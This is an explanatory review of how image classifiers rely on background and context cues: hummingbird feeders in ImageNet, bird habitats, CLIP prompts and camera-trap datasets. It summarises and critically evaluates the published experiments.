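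### What counts as part of the object

Singla and Feizi define core attributes as those that are "always a part of the object definition", and spurious ones as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. This is close to the relevance standard, with the object's parts counted as relevant. Their original instructions told workers that an attribute was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable when its legs are out of sight. Under the later definition, limbs are core even if a network can recognise a dog without them.

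The paper also has a formal version. Let L be the label, C the core features and S the spurious ones. Then L and S are independent once C is known:

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C).

Under this definition, the water adds no information about what the animal is for someone who already knows everything about the duck's body. Singla and Feizi admit that the definition is incomplete, since other factors may connect the three in practice. It also assumes that C is known, but photographs often show C poorly, and the water does add information when the duck is distant and blurred.

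Whether a pattern is core also depends on the label. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron that responds to flowers, which is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly", because butterflies often sit on flowers. Of the spurious neurons in the full set of 5,000 pairs, 63.8% were core for some other label. A network trained on ImageNet has to detect flowers, so it almost inevitably can use them as a cue for butterflies.

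### Sorting photographs by the strength of the cue

Wang and colleagues used the same neurons to sort the photographs within each label. An image's *spuriosity* is the average, over the label's spurious neurons, of

(neuron's value in this image − its mean for the label) / its standard deviation for the label.

Images of otters score high when the otter is in rippling water and low when it is on land. Sorting images by this score requires no editing, so it avoids the artefacts that adding noise or pasting would introduce.

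The researchers tested 89 networks on the 357 labels with at least one spurious neuron, comparing the ten test images with the strongest cues for each label to the ten with the weakest. Accuracy was 10 to 30 points lower on the images with the weakest cues. The cue need not explain the whole difference, because otters on land, for instance, may also be harder to recognise if they are further from the camera. The gap varied much more between labels than between networks, and networks tended to have trouble with the same labels (an average correlation of 0.69). Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter far more than the training method. This is plausible, but nearly all 89 networks had trained on ImageNet, so the study hardly varied the data.

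For 15.7% of the labels, networks did worse when the cue was strong. The most striking case is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on photographs that showed a lot of the car's body. ImageNet also has several labels for cars, and one of those is a reasonable choice for a photograph of a whole car. In the five labels where this reversal was most extreme, 80% of the strong-cue test images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the weak-cue images. Many of the errors are probably correct labels for another object in the picture.

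Wang and colleagues also used the ranking to choose the 100 images per label with the weakest cues, then retrained only the last layer of each of five networks on those images. This took minutes and brought the average gap below 5 points, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

The choice of test can change which networks look bad. In Singla and colleagues' noise tests, CLIP's vision transformers depended more on the surroundings than any other networks. On the sorted photographs, however, CLIP did better on weak-cue images than its accuracy on strong-cue images would predict. Noise and a missing cue evidently affect a network in different ways, and the photographs are closer to what a user would encounter.

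### A feeder with no hummingbird

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use a narrower test, calling a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough to make the network predict a class when no object of that class is in the image. They accept that people use context too, and that a network may associate feeders with hummingbirds without doing damage.

Their search begins, like that of Singla and Feizi, with the contribution of each neuron to a label's score. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which these contributions vary most among the training images of that label. The score for label k becomes a sum with one term per direction:

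f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant.

A direction can pick out a minority of a class's photographs. A feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, and part of one is visible in another 15%. Such a cue adds little to a neuron's average contribution but a lot to the variation between images. This may be why the feeder is missing from Salient ImageNet, where the top five neurons for "hummingbird" all respond to similar pictures. Salient ImageNet has no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 labels that Neuhaus and colleagues later chose for their own test set.

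An algorithm shows what a direction represents by starting from a plain grey image and changing the pixels, within a limit, to raise α. For one hummingbird direction, the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird. For each label, the researchers computed such images for the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten for which the network's confidence in the label was highest. One researcher inspected these ten for every label, which took about 13 hours in total, and a second checked the findings. They agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 labels. Salient ImageNet's list is longer, at 630, because it used a weaker criterion under which a region only had to lie outside the object.

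Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings on real photographs. They searched OpenImages, a collection of nine million pictures, for images that contained the cue but not the object, and added pictures of feeders from Flickr. They found feeders without birds that four different networks all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these feeders had bees on them, so the networks gave the wrong label even though "bee" is also an ImageNet label.

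The paper distinguishes two ways in which a cue does harm:

- In a *spurious class extension*, the network applies a label to images that have only the cue. Empty feeders become hummingbirds, graffiti becomes a freight car and eucalyptus leaves become a koala. Ordinary test accuracy is unlikely to reveal this, because the test photographs of hummingbirds contain hummingbirds and there is no label for empty feeders.
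- In a *spurious shared feature*, two classes have the cue in common and the network assigns it to the one where it is more frequent. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the network labels many fountains "fireboat". These errors do lower ordinary accuracy.

The bees on the feeder are an example of both effects. The feeder leads the classifier to label pictures "hummingbird" when they contain no hummingbird, and its flower-like parts are a cue for both hummingbirds and bees.

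For a larger test, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a set of 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, none showing the object. They score a network by AUC, here the chance that it gives the label a higher probability on a photograph of the object than on one of the cue alone. ConvNeXt-L, a large network, averaged 0.803 after training on the 1,000 labels. A version first trained on ImageNet-21k, a bigger collection whose labels include bird feeders, averaged 0.910. *SpurLens* (2025) uses the same 100 classes to test language models that accept images.

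These figures do not measure how often networks label an empty feeder as a hummingbird, because a photograph entered the set only if at least two of four networks had already misclassified it. A network with a high AUC can also make many errors. The second ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill".

### Subtracting the feeder

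Once the score is a sum, the simplest remedy is to leave out the harmful terms. Neuhaus and colleagues call this SpuFix:

new score for k = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the harmful directions l.

It needs no retraining, and it removes a cue's contribution only where that contribution is positive. For a different network, the researchers find the direction whose values vary most closely with α over the training images and subtract it.

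| Network | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, 1,000 labels only | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5, 1,000 labels only | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The large gain is for the network in which the researchers found the cues. Elsewhere SpuFix costs almost nothing but also achieves much less.

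The images in this test were selected with the help of the same α values that SpuFix subtracts, so the test could overstate how well SpuFix works. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore gathered ten feeder photographs without using any network. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled six of them "hummingbird" before the fix and three after it, and its average probability for "hummingbird" fell from 0.57 to 0.13. For ten pictures of flags without flagpoles, the errors fell from seven to none. Six out of ten is a high rate, and although the samples are tiny, the feeder photographs are the paper's best evidence of how the network responds to feeders in images that were not selected using a network.

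### A flame that helps and a sky that hurts

Singla and colleagues studied a network's mistakes and found that spurious cues could either help or hurt its classifications. In one photograph most of a matchstick was outside the frame, and the network recognised it by the flame. In another, what looks like a cloudy sky led the network to label a fireboat "airship".

To see which was more common, they compared the images wrongly given each label with those correctly given it. For 84 labels, the misclassified images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious cue caused the errors. For 17 labels, the misclassified images had misleadingly strong core features and weaker spurious features than the correctly classified ones. The other 223 labels analyzed fitted neither pattern.

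So cues hurt in 83% of the clear cases, but that figure counts labels, and we can infer little from it about photographs. A cue may explain most of a label's few false alarms and also a much larger number of its correct answers. Singla and colleagues warn that removing spurious features completely "may have unintended consequences", and they recommend looking at each class separately.

Their training method, core risk minimization (CoRM), follows this advice up to a point. It minimises the average loss on images

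x* = x + z ⊙ (1 − c),

where z is random noise, c is a mask that equals 1 on the core region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The object stays clean while its surroundings become noisy. If no core region is known, c is 1 everywhere and the method reduces to standard training, so a network could still learn to recognise a match by its flame. In practice the researchers added noise to only about half of the training batches, and penalised the network when its loss was sensitive to pixels outside the core.

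A ResNet-50 trained in this way scored 63.9% on images with noisy surroundings, compared with 52.0% after standard training. Because its training included the same type of noise, some of the gain may come from tolerance for noise and have little to do with context. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 74.4% to 75.0%.

### When the object is small

For 15 ImageNet labels, all five inspected neurons were spurious. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) made these labels into a separate dataset of 19,097 training and 750 test images, with an outline of every object. The labels include "ski", "snorkel", "hockey puck", "balance beam" and "space bar". Most of the objects are small or thin and lie away from the centre, next to something easier to see. A space bar, for instance, is a plain strip below several rows of keys. Howler monkeys are one exception, as they are fairly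 large but nearly always sit among leaves.

Moayeri and colleagues removed the objects by greying out the silhouette, greying out its box, or covering the box with background, much as Xiao and colleagues had done for ImageNet-9. In every version, a vision transformer choosing among all 1,000 labels still gave more than half of the images their original label. A ResNet-50 with a last layer trained for just these 15 labels scored 94.3% on whole images and 67.4% when background covered the object, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Retraining the last layer with CoRM and a balanced set of images lowered the score with the object covered only to 63.9%, and the score on whole images fell to 91.3%.

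These cues are clearly harmful by the standard of Neuhaus and colleagues, but the dataset gives a network little reason to ignore them. ImageNet classifiers usually receive only the central part of a photograph, and this crop sometimes cuts out the object. When the crop removes the puck but the correct label is still "puck", a network can get it right only by using the players and the ice.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied object size and position directly. They cut the box around each object out of an ImageNet photograph and filled the hole with synthetic background. They then pasted the box at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own background or one from a random class. They call the resulting dataset Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the networks they tested, which scored 85.9%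 on unedited photographs.

| Share of the image the object fills | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |

When the object is in the centre, a random background lowers accuracy by 12 points if the object fills a quarter of the image and by 39 if it fills a sixteenth. Position matters much less, since moving an object to the corner never lowers accuracy by as much as 10 points. Some of the loss on random backgrounds must come from the pasting, because a rectangle of meadow stands out more on a street than on the meadow it came from.

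This pattern is roughly what the earlier calculation with cows and camels predicts, since an object becomes a less reliable cue as it shrinks. The low scores in the top row are therefore only partly the networks' fault, but a fair amount of the loss is avoidable. When Fatima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images from every combination, its accuracy on the smallest centred objects rose from 46% to 62% on their own backgrounds, and from 12% to 55% on random ones. The objects had therefore contained enough information for the network to do better. Methods designed for rare groups added little to ordinary training. Deep feature reweighting gained about 2 points on the hardest combinations, and *Just Train Twice* lost 11.

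### The same feeder with and without its bird

Two photographs might show the same garden feeder, one with a hummingbird blurred to a streak and the other with no bird. By Singla and Feizi's definition, the feeder is spurious in both, whatever the network answers, because it is not part of a hummingbird. By the definition of Neuhaus and colleagues, the first photograph cannot show harm, because "hummingbird" is correct there. The second can, but only if the network still answers "hummingbird".

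An example with invented numbers shows why the two photographs deserve different treatment. Suppose a hummingbird appears in 20% of a camera's pictures of a feeder and in 0.1% of its pictures of the rest of the garden. Suppose also that a hummingbird leaves a streak in 90% of the pictures it appears in, and that a moving leaf or something similar leaves a streak in 5% of the pictures without a hummingbird. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture contains a hummingbird is 82% if there is a streak at the feeder, 2% if there is a streak elsewhere, and below 3% if there is a feeder but no streak. A good classifier would rely heavily on the feeder in the first photograph and still not report a bird in the second.

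In ImageNet's training data, hummingbird feeders appear only in images labeled "hummingbird", so a network trained on that data has no chance to learn that a feeder can be empty. The association between feeder and bird is sound but far too strong, because the data has no photographs of empty feeders to weaken it.

The limited set of labels can reasonably excuse some of the network's errors on Spurious ImageNet, but not those involving bees, because the correct label was available for those photographs. None of the 1,000 labels is "feeder", so "hummingbird" may be the least bad label for a photograph of a feeder with no bird.

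SpuFix subtracts the feeder's contribution whether or not a bird is in the photograph. That should reduce false reports from an empty feeder, but also make the network less likely to recognise a hummingbird blurred into a streak. ImageNet accuracy barely drops, but it is a poor measure of this loss because ImageNet objects fill about half of the frame on average. Whoever runs the garden camera would need to test the fix on both blurred birds and empty feeders.

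## Marsh, nest and sky: surroundings as evidence for a bird's species

A feeder is evidence for a hummingbird because hummingbirds visit feeders, and birdwatchers reason in the same way about woods, marshes and fields. *Four Keys to Bird Identification* (2009), on the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's All About Birds website, lists habitat as one of the four keys, along with size and shape, colour pattern and behaviour. It compares two medium-sized flycatchers with yellow bellies, the Great Crested Flycatcher and the Western Kingbird, whose ranges overlap in a narrow strip in the centre of North America. There, the Great Crested Flycatcher lives in woods or along their edges and usually hunts among the upper branches, while the kingbird hunts from fences, wires and dead trees in open country. A birdwatcher there who can make out only that a bird has a yellow belly and is perched on a fence wire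 has good reason to guess that it is a kingbird.

### Habitat as the first and last question

Identifying birds is "all about probability", according to All About Birds' *Bird ID Skills*. Field guides show many sparrows with rusty heads, but one in a bed of reeds is probably a Swamp Sparrow, one in a pine wood is more likely a Chipping Sparrow, and one along a fencerow could well be a Field Sparrow. Birding University's *Foundations of Field ID* says habitat helps with identification at several scales, since a brushy fencerow and an open lawn a few steps away attract different sparrows.

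Cornell advises people to consider habitat both before and after they look at the bird. In a training video from All About Birds, two birdwatchers find a Limpkin, a brown wading bird, in a Florida swamp. They identify it by its size, its long bill, its white speckles and the way it probes the mud, and then ask whether a Limpkin could be in such a place in mid-January. The question works as a check, because they would have reason to look again if a Limpkin were unlikely there. It adds no new evidence, since they had already used the swamp to judge which birds to expect. Cornell warns that people who accept only the birds they expect will have trouble finding rare ones. A classifier usually has a single photograph and no chance of a longer look, so it matters more that it gives the habitat the right weight the first time.

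*Habitat Galleries*, an announcement from Cornell's bird identification app Merlin, calls habitat a "quick, reliable shortcut". This shortcut can fail when conditions change, as a neural network's can. Many species breed in one kind of habitat and spend the winter in another, so the app sorts its habitat photographs by season.

Habitat is most useful when the birds look almost the same. All About Birds' *Acadian Flycatcher* describes the dozen or more flycatcher species in the genus *Empidonax* as "maddeningly similar". Even scientists who catch and measure these birds often have trouble telling them apart, according to Houston Audubon's *Acadian Flycatcher*. Mature, wet woodland is a useful clue to the Acadian in the breeding season, but a silent bird is much harder to name during migration.

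### What ties the background to the bird

A bird's habitat is connected to its species because birds choose where to feed and breed, but the strength of the connection varies by species. Some of the Cornell habitat descriptions that Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) collected for *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* are very broad. Mallards live in almost any wetland and also visit city parks and back gardens. Black Terns nest in freshwater marshes but winter in coastal lagoons, in marshes and on the open ocean, so open ocean is evidence against a Black Tern in the nesting season but not in winter. Some species also live in places that are surprising for their type of bird. The Killdeer is a plover, but All About Birds' *Building Skills* describes it as often far from water, in places such as car parks and driveways.

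A nest is linked to the species more directly than a marsh is, because a bird built it. NestWatch's *Identifying Nests and Eggs*, from Cornell's nest-monitoring project, explains that a nest's shape and materials can identify the builder. Orioles weave a hanging pouch with an opening at the top, and vireos usually hang a nest below a forked branch. Gnatcatchers build thimble-shaped nests on top of branches, according to All About Birds' *Top Three Signs That Birds Are Nesting Near You*. Unlike the trees in the background, a nest can therefore distinguish species that live in the same wood. Causally, a nest is more like plumage than like a marsh, since the builder's species determines what it looks like.

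A bird in a nest may not belong to the species that built it. Brown-headed Cowbirds never build nests and lay their eggs in those of other birds. The common cuckoo of Europe does the same. NestWatch's *Brown-headed Cowbirds* reports over 220 cowbird host species. One of NestWatch's photographs shows a cowbird chick beside a smaller White-eyed Vireo chick in the vireos' nest. A classifier that relied on the nest would label both chicks "vireo". The chicks themselves differ, since the corners of a young cowbird's mouth are bright red, while those of most songbird chicks are yellow or pale.

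Woodland Trust's *Bird nest identification* (2026) notes that some birds also reuse old nests or take over those of other species. NestWatch shows a nest box in which a Carolina Chickadee and a Northern House Wren had both built. Some of the leafy bundles in trees are squirrel nests. A nest is therefore strong evidence of which species built it, but somewhat weaker evidence of which species is using it. It always indicates the wrong species for a young cowbird, because cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests.

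A bird surrounded by sky is usually flying, and Cornell counts flight as behaviour, which is a separate key to identification from habitat. Sky may therefore make some species more likely than others, since a swallow presumably spends more of its day in the air than a wren. But a close photograph of a flying bird leaves out the marsh or wood below, so it gives no habitat cue. Sky also doesn't prove that a bird is flying, because a kingbird perched on a wire often has only sky behind it.

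### Recognising the habitat in the first place

A classifier can use habitat as evidence only if it can recognise the habitat. *Identifying Habitat Elements from Bird Images Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes four networks trained to sort bird photographs into ten kinds of surroundings, such as tree trunks. The networks' accuracy on the test photographs ranged from 89.5% to 95.5%. The researchers had preferred photographs with clear surroundings and removed those with blurred backgrounds, so accuracy would probably be lower on typical bird photographs, in which the background is often out of focus.

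Finer distinctions between habitats are much harder. *Habitat Classification from Ground-Level Imagery Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports human accuracy of only about 63%, and notes that experts in the field also consider soil, climate and the species present. A photograph may well be enough to tell a wood from a fence in open country, which is the distinction needed to separate the two yellow-bellied flycatchers, but not to tell apart two kinds of grassland.

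### Moving birds onto one another's backgrounds

Nguyen and Nguyen tested whether a stronger or weaker link to habitat changes how well a network identifies birds. They used a ResNet-50 and TransFG, a vision transformer designed to tell similar classes apart. They took photographs from CUB and NABirds, a North American collection with 555 classes. Some NABirds classes separate the males, females and young of one species.

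First they cut the birds out of the training photographs. They filled the holes with LaMa, a network that paints in missing parts of an image, and pasted the birds onto the emptied backgrounds in one of three ways:

- same species: the background comes from another photograph of that species;
- same habitat: it comes from a group of species with similar habitats;
- unrelated: it comes from a species outside that group, so that an albatross may appear in a forest.

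An algorithm formed the habitat groups by comparing the words in the written descriptions. It sorted CUB's 200 species into 50 groups and NABirds' 555 classes into 196, an average of four species per group in CUB and fewer than three classes per group in NABirds. Some NABirds groups may be mostly the male and female of one species. The groups' backgrounds are therefore much more specific than the water and forest backgrounds in Waterbirds.

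The training set kept the original photographs alongside the pasted images, so the unrelated backgrounds weakened the link between species and habitat without removing it. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy on CUB.

| Test photographs | Originals only | With same-species backgrounds | With same-habitat backgrounds | With unrelated backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.81% | 87.02% | 87.04% | 86.26% |
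| Background replaced by black | 76.08% | 76.75% | 77.80% | 78.94% |
| Bird removed and hole filled | 5.51% | 5.99% | 5.29% | 3.45% |
| Large black box over the bird | 60.41% | 61.10% | 60.70% | 58.84% |

On unaltered photographs, same-habitat backgrounds raised accuracy on CUB by 0.23 percentage points, or about 13 test images. Nguyen and Nguyen report no repeated runs, and retraining the same network from a different random start might change the result by as much. The largest gain on unaltered photographs was 0.83 points, for the ResNet-50 on NABirds.

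The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. For both networks on both datasets, accuracy on unaltered photographs was lowest with unrelated backgrounds, higher with the originals alone, and highest with the two kinds of matching background. If the order were random, each combination of network and dataset would have a one in twelve chance of showing this pattern. The four combinations are not independent, since they share photographs and pasted images, but a coincidence still seems unlikely.

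The fairer comparison is between same-species and unrelated backgrounds, as with the background gap on ImageNet-9, because both training sets contain pasted birds. The next table shows the advantage of same-species backgrounds in percentage points.

| Network and dataset | Unaltered photographs | Large box over the bird |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.76 | 2.26 |
| TransFG, CUB | 0.50 | 1.42 |
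| ResNet-50, NABirds | 1.51 | 2.70 |
| TransFG, NABirds | 0.99 | 3.06 |

The matching background helped roughly two to three times as much when a box covered the bird, as the two-cue calculation for cows and camels predicts. When Nguyen and Nguyen instead put eight small boxes on each bird, the benefit of a matching background grew for the ResNet-50 but not for TransFG, which still identified most of the birds.

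The ranking reversed when the background was black. Networks trained on unrelated backgrounds then did best in all four combinations, and TransFG's accuracy on CUB rose from 81.74% to 86.99%. Training on same-species backgrounds raised it to 85.54%, so most of the gain came from training on pasted birds. The remainder suggests that unrelated backgrounds made the network rely more on the bird, though they slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

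With the bird removed, the ResNet-50 still classified 5.51% of CUB's photographs correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing. TransFG classified 7.34% correctly on NABirds, where guessing among 555 classes would give about 0.2%. Some of this accuracy must come from habitat, but some may come from traces of the bird, such as a smooth patch in its shape left by LaMa, or a surviving shadow or reflection. Training on unrelated backgrounds lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.45%, but this doesn't show how much came from each, because those backgrounds contained filled holes where birds of other species had been. The training would therefore have discouraged the use of both habitat and traces.

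Photographs of the same place without the animal would avoid the problem. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025) includes both real and synthetic background videos, though its networks classify animals' behaviour, not their species. On videos with animals, networks trained only on backgrounds scored at least 65 to 70% as high as networks trained with the animals in view. Surroundings evidently contain a lot of information about behaviour too.

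Nguyen and Nguyen also tested their bird networks on photographs mostly from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. They report average gains of 0.76 points for the CUB species and 0.48 for the NABirds classes. These averages are slightly too favourable because they use whichever kind of matching background did better for each network. Still, the gains persisted on these new photographs, so the networks had probably learned something about habitat that holds outside the original collections.

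### Describing the habitat in words

CLIP can receive information about habitat as text. In the usual method, a species c has a set of written descriptions D_c, and its score for an image x is the average similarity

score(c) = (1/|D_c|) × Σ s(x, d), summed over the descriptions d in D_c,

where s measures how well an image and a text match. Each description includes the name of the species. CLIP then chooses the species with the highest score.

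Nguyen and Nguyen added Cornell's habitat text to three sets of descriptions of the birds' appearance. Averaged over three versions of CLIP, accuracy on CUB rose by 0.62 to 1.10 points, and the largest gain on NABirds was 0.99 points. They report a larger gain of 4.63 points on CUB after adding 30 training images per species, but only for one of the three sets of descriptions. With that set, the extra images had lowered CLIP's accuracy. The smallest version fell from 52.35% to 46.43%, so the habitat text mostly recovered lost accuracy. With the other two sets, the gains were 1.25 and 0.56 points.

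Averaging over several texts can improve accuracy regardless of what they mean. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions in CLIP's prompts with random words and strings of characters. Accuracy on CUB rose from 51.28% to 52.38%, almost the same as the 52.47% with descriptions written by a language model. A one-point gain on CUB is therefore weak evidence that CLIP understands habitats such as marshes.

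This objection applies only in part to the habitat experiment, which already averaged over several descriptions before adding the habitat text. When Roth and colleagues gave every species the same randomly chosen descriptions, doubling the number of descriptions raised accuracy on CUB only from 52.64% to 52.72%, so more averaging alone would probably not have produced the whole gain. A better control would be to give each bird the habitat text of an unrelated species. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) separates the effect of meaning from that of averaging in a similar way and finds that well-chosen descriptions do help.

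The name of the species still matters far more than the description. On iNaturalist's birds, CLIP with appearance descriptions from a language model averaged about 38% when the prompts used common names and 8% when they used scientific names, although the descriptions had the same content. CLIP seems to get little from the text without a familiar name, so small gains from habitat descriptions may reflect how CLIP processes text more than how useful habitat is.

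Training CLIP on such descriptions is a better test of their content. In *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions*, Saha, Van Horn and Maji (2024) trained the model on half of CUB's species and tested it on the other half. A language model wrote the descriptions of appearance and habitat, and the dataset supplied the taxonomy, such as the bird's family.

| Text used in training and testing | Accuracy on new CUB species |
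|---|---|
| Name only | 50.81% |
| Taxonomy | 53.07% |
| Appearance | 53.34% |
| Habitat | 53.69% |
| Appearance and habitat | 54.01% |
| All three | 54.23% |

Habitat text helped at least as much as a description of the bird, and the two together did slightly better than either alone. Saha and colleagues suggest that habitat text helps because it describes the backgrounds of the photographs. But taxonomic text, which describes no background, achieved most of the same gain, so much of the improvement over names alone may come from training on richer text. Their prompt to the language model also asked for geographic location, which a photograph shows only indirectly. Testing the trained model on photographs with changed backgrounds would show how much it uses them.

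### Birds against the sky

If habitat helps, classifiers might do worse on birds in flight, whose habitat is out of view. Nguyen and Nguyen used a segmentation network to find sky in the test photographs and counted every photograph with sky as one of a flying bird. These made up about 10% of CUB's photographs and 11.4% of NABirds'. Eight trained networks were on average 1.31 points less accurate on these photographs than on the rest in CUB, and 6.92 points less accurate in NABirds. CLIP was 2.02 points less accurate on them in CUB and 4.08 points less accurate in NABirds.

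Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the difference to the missing habitat, but their method does not isolate that cause. It would count a heron standing in a marsh under a strip of sky as flying, even though the heron's habitat is in full view. Birds that are actually in flight tend to be smaller in the frame, have their wings spread, and are often backlit, any of which could cause errors. The sky photographs may also show different species. If most show gulls and hawks, the lower accuracy could reflect how hard those birds are to identify.

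The two datasets also contain similar shares of sky photographs, yet the drop is five times as large in NABirds. Something other than the sky must account for much of that difference, perhaps the separate classes for different plumages of the same species.

If this explanation is right, networks that rely less on habitat should lose less accuracy against the sky. The published results don't allow this check, because some rows for the different training methods seem to be mislabelled. On CUB, combining the sky and non-sky accuracies for "same habitat" gives almost exactly the overall figure reported elsewhere for "unrelated", and vice versa. A better experiment would compare birds of the same species, size and pose against sky and against their habitat.

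### Biological image models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models learn from far more photographs of wildlife. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model, on 214 million images of organisms paired with their names and taxonomy. Given only the class names, it identified 74.9% of NABirds test photographs, compared with 66.5% for CLIP. The labels contained no habitat information, but the model's representations of freshwater fish became more distinct from those of other fish as the training set grew. On a test that includes predicting the habitats of fish, a simple classifier on top of the model scored 39.8%, compared with 27.9% for one on top of CLIP.

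Gu and colleagues attribute this to taxonomy, since related species tend to share both body form and ecology. The water and riverbed in the photographs could also produce the separation. We can't tell these explanations apart from a plot of the representations, but we could do so by showing the model the same fish in different surroundings.

Heatmaps seem to offer a more direct answer. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) recommends them for checking why a model chose a species, and warns that classifiers may rely on background that merely correlates with where a species occurs. *Optimizing Image Capture for Computer Vision-Powered Taxonomic Identification and Trait Recognition* (2025) shows how a heatmap for BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2, changed for a photograph of a golden poison frog. The highlighted area covered the surrounding habitat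 but shrank to the frog when the researchers removed the background. This is only one image, and removing the background left the model little to respond to except the frog.

*How many labels do you need?* (2026) measured the influence of habitat on models whose task was to tell whether an underwater photograph contained any fish. It used 250 photographs from five habitats and calculated silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when the members of a group lie close together and far from other groups. A ResNet-50's representations scored 0.62 when grouped by habitat and only 0.17 when grouped by the presence of fish. Those of an adapted DINOv2, a vision transformer first trained on unlabelled images, scored 0.26 by habitat and 0.66 by the presence of fish.

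The paper concludes that DINOv2's representations do not vary with habitat, but this is too strong, because 0.26 still indicates some grouping by habitat. The paper also predicts that the ResNet-50 will fail at new sites. That is a reasonable worry when the task is to find fish, because a seabed can look the same whether or not a fish is in front of it. But when the task is to name the species, a model that discarded all information about habitat would lose useful evidence.

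*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) changes CLIP so that the background has little effect on how it classifies an object. Afterwards, CLIP's ability to name the scene itself collapsed, even when that was the task. The paper acknowledges that the method may reduce performance where the environment is a vital signal. Identifying an *Empidonax* flycatcher in the woods where it breeds is a clear example.

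In some photographs, the bird alone is not enough to identify the species. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a model should either name the bird or decline and give a reason, such as that the identification requires its call. On photographs where the species could be identified, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025, were right less than 13% of the time. Models that declined generally gave the wrong reason.

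The benchmark suggests where habitat could help most, though it does not measure the use of habitat. For a silent *Empidonax* in a wet Virginia wood in June, "probably an Acadian Flycatcher" is a better answer than a confident identification or a refusal. In September, when other species pass through the same wood, that answer would deserve much less confidence.

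## Camera traps, range maps and mushrooms: location as a shortcut and as an input

A silent *Empidonax* flycatcher in a wet Virginia wood in June is probably an Acadian. A classifier could use the location as a clue by learning from its training photographs to recognise the place by its scenery, but camera traps show how this can fail. It could instead take the place and date as separate inputs, as identification apps such as iNaturalist and Merlin do.

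### The same animals in front of new cameras

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. Ecologists use camera traps to monitor wildlife and get far more pictures than they can easily sort by hand. Beery and colleagues, who published the three cow photographs, chose camera traps for their measurements because the background at each camera hardly changes and no photographer decides what to include.

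"Recognition in Terra Incognita" uses images from 20 camera locations chosen at random in the American Southwest, a region small enough that the animals and plants vary little between locations. Each of the 57,868 images shows one of 15 kinds of animal, such as bobcats and coyotes, or no animal. Ten cameras supplied the training images, nine were used only for testing, and one was used to choose the training settings. At the ten training cameras, the researchers trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days.

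The table gives the error rates of an Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, with empty images excluded. The cameras take bursts of up to five frames. The last row uses a lenient measure that counts a burst as correct if the network classifies any of its frames correctly.

| What the network receives | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
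| Animal cropped out with a box | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |
| Cropped animal, best frame of each burst | 5.5% | 12.1% | 6.5 points |

In every row, errors were more than twice as frequent at the new cameras as at the familiar ones. More pictures from the same places would not have helped much, since the network correctly classified 80.6% of cropped animals at new cameras when trained on a quarter of the images and only 83.4% when trained on all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimated that a species needed about 20 times as many training images to reach the same error rate at new cameras as at familiar ones.

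Finding animals transferred to new cameras much better than identifying them. Detectors that only drew a box around each animal scored about 77% at familiar cameras and 70 to 71% at new ones on a standard measure of detection accuracy. When the researchers judged each burst of photos by the frame in which the detector was most confident, the score was about 85% at both familiar and new cameras.

### How a backdrop can stand in for a species list

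Each camera in the study had its own mix of species. Because a camera never moves, the same boulder or fence post appears in the same corner of thousands of pictures. A network can identify the camera from a few such patterns, much as the X-ray network identified hospitals, and then learn which species usually appear there.

Suppose that a camera beside a stream always has the same boulder in view, and that 80% of the animals it photographs are raccoons and 5% are bobcats. A night picture shows a grey blur that could equally well be either. Because raccoons are 16 times as common as bobcats at this camera, a network that recognises the boulder can guess "raccoon" and be right for about 94% of such blurs. At a new camera with a similar boulder, the network will still favour raccoons by 16 to 1, even if bobcats are more common there.

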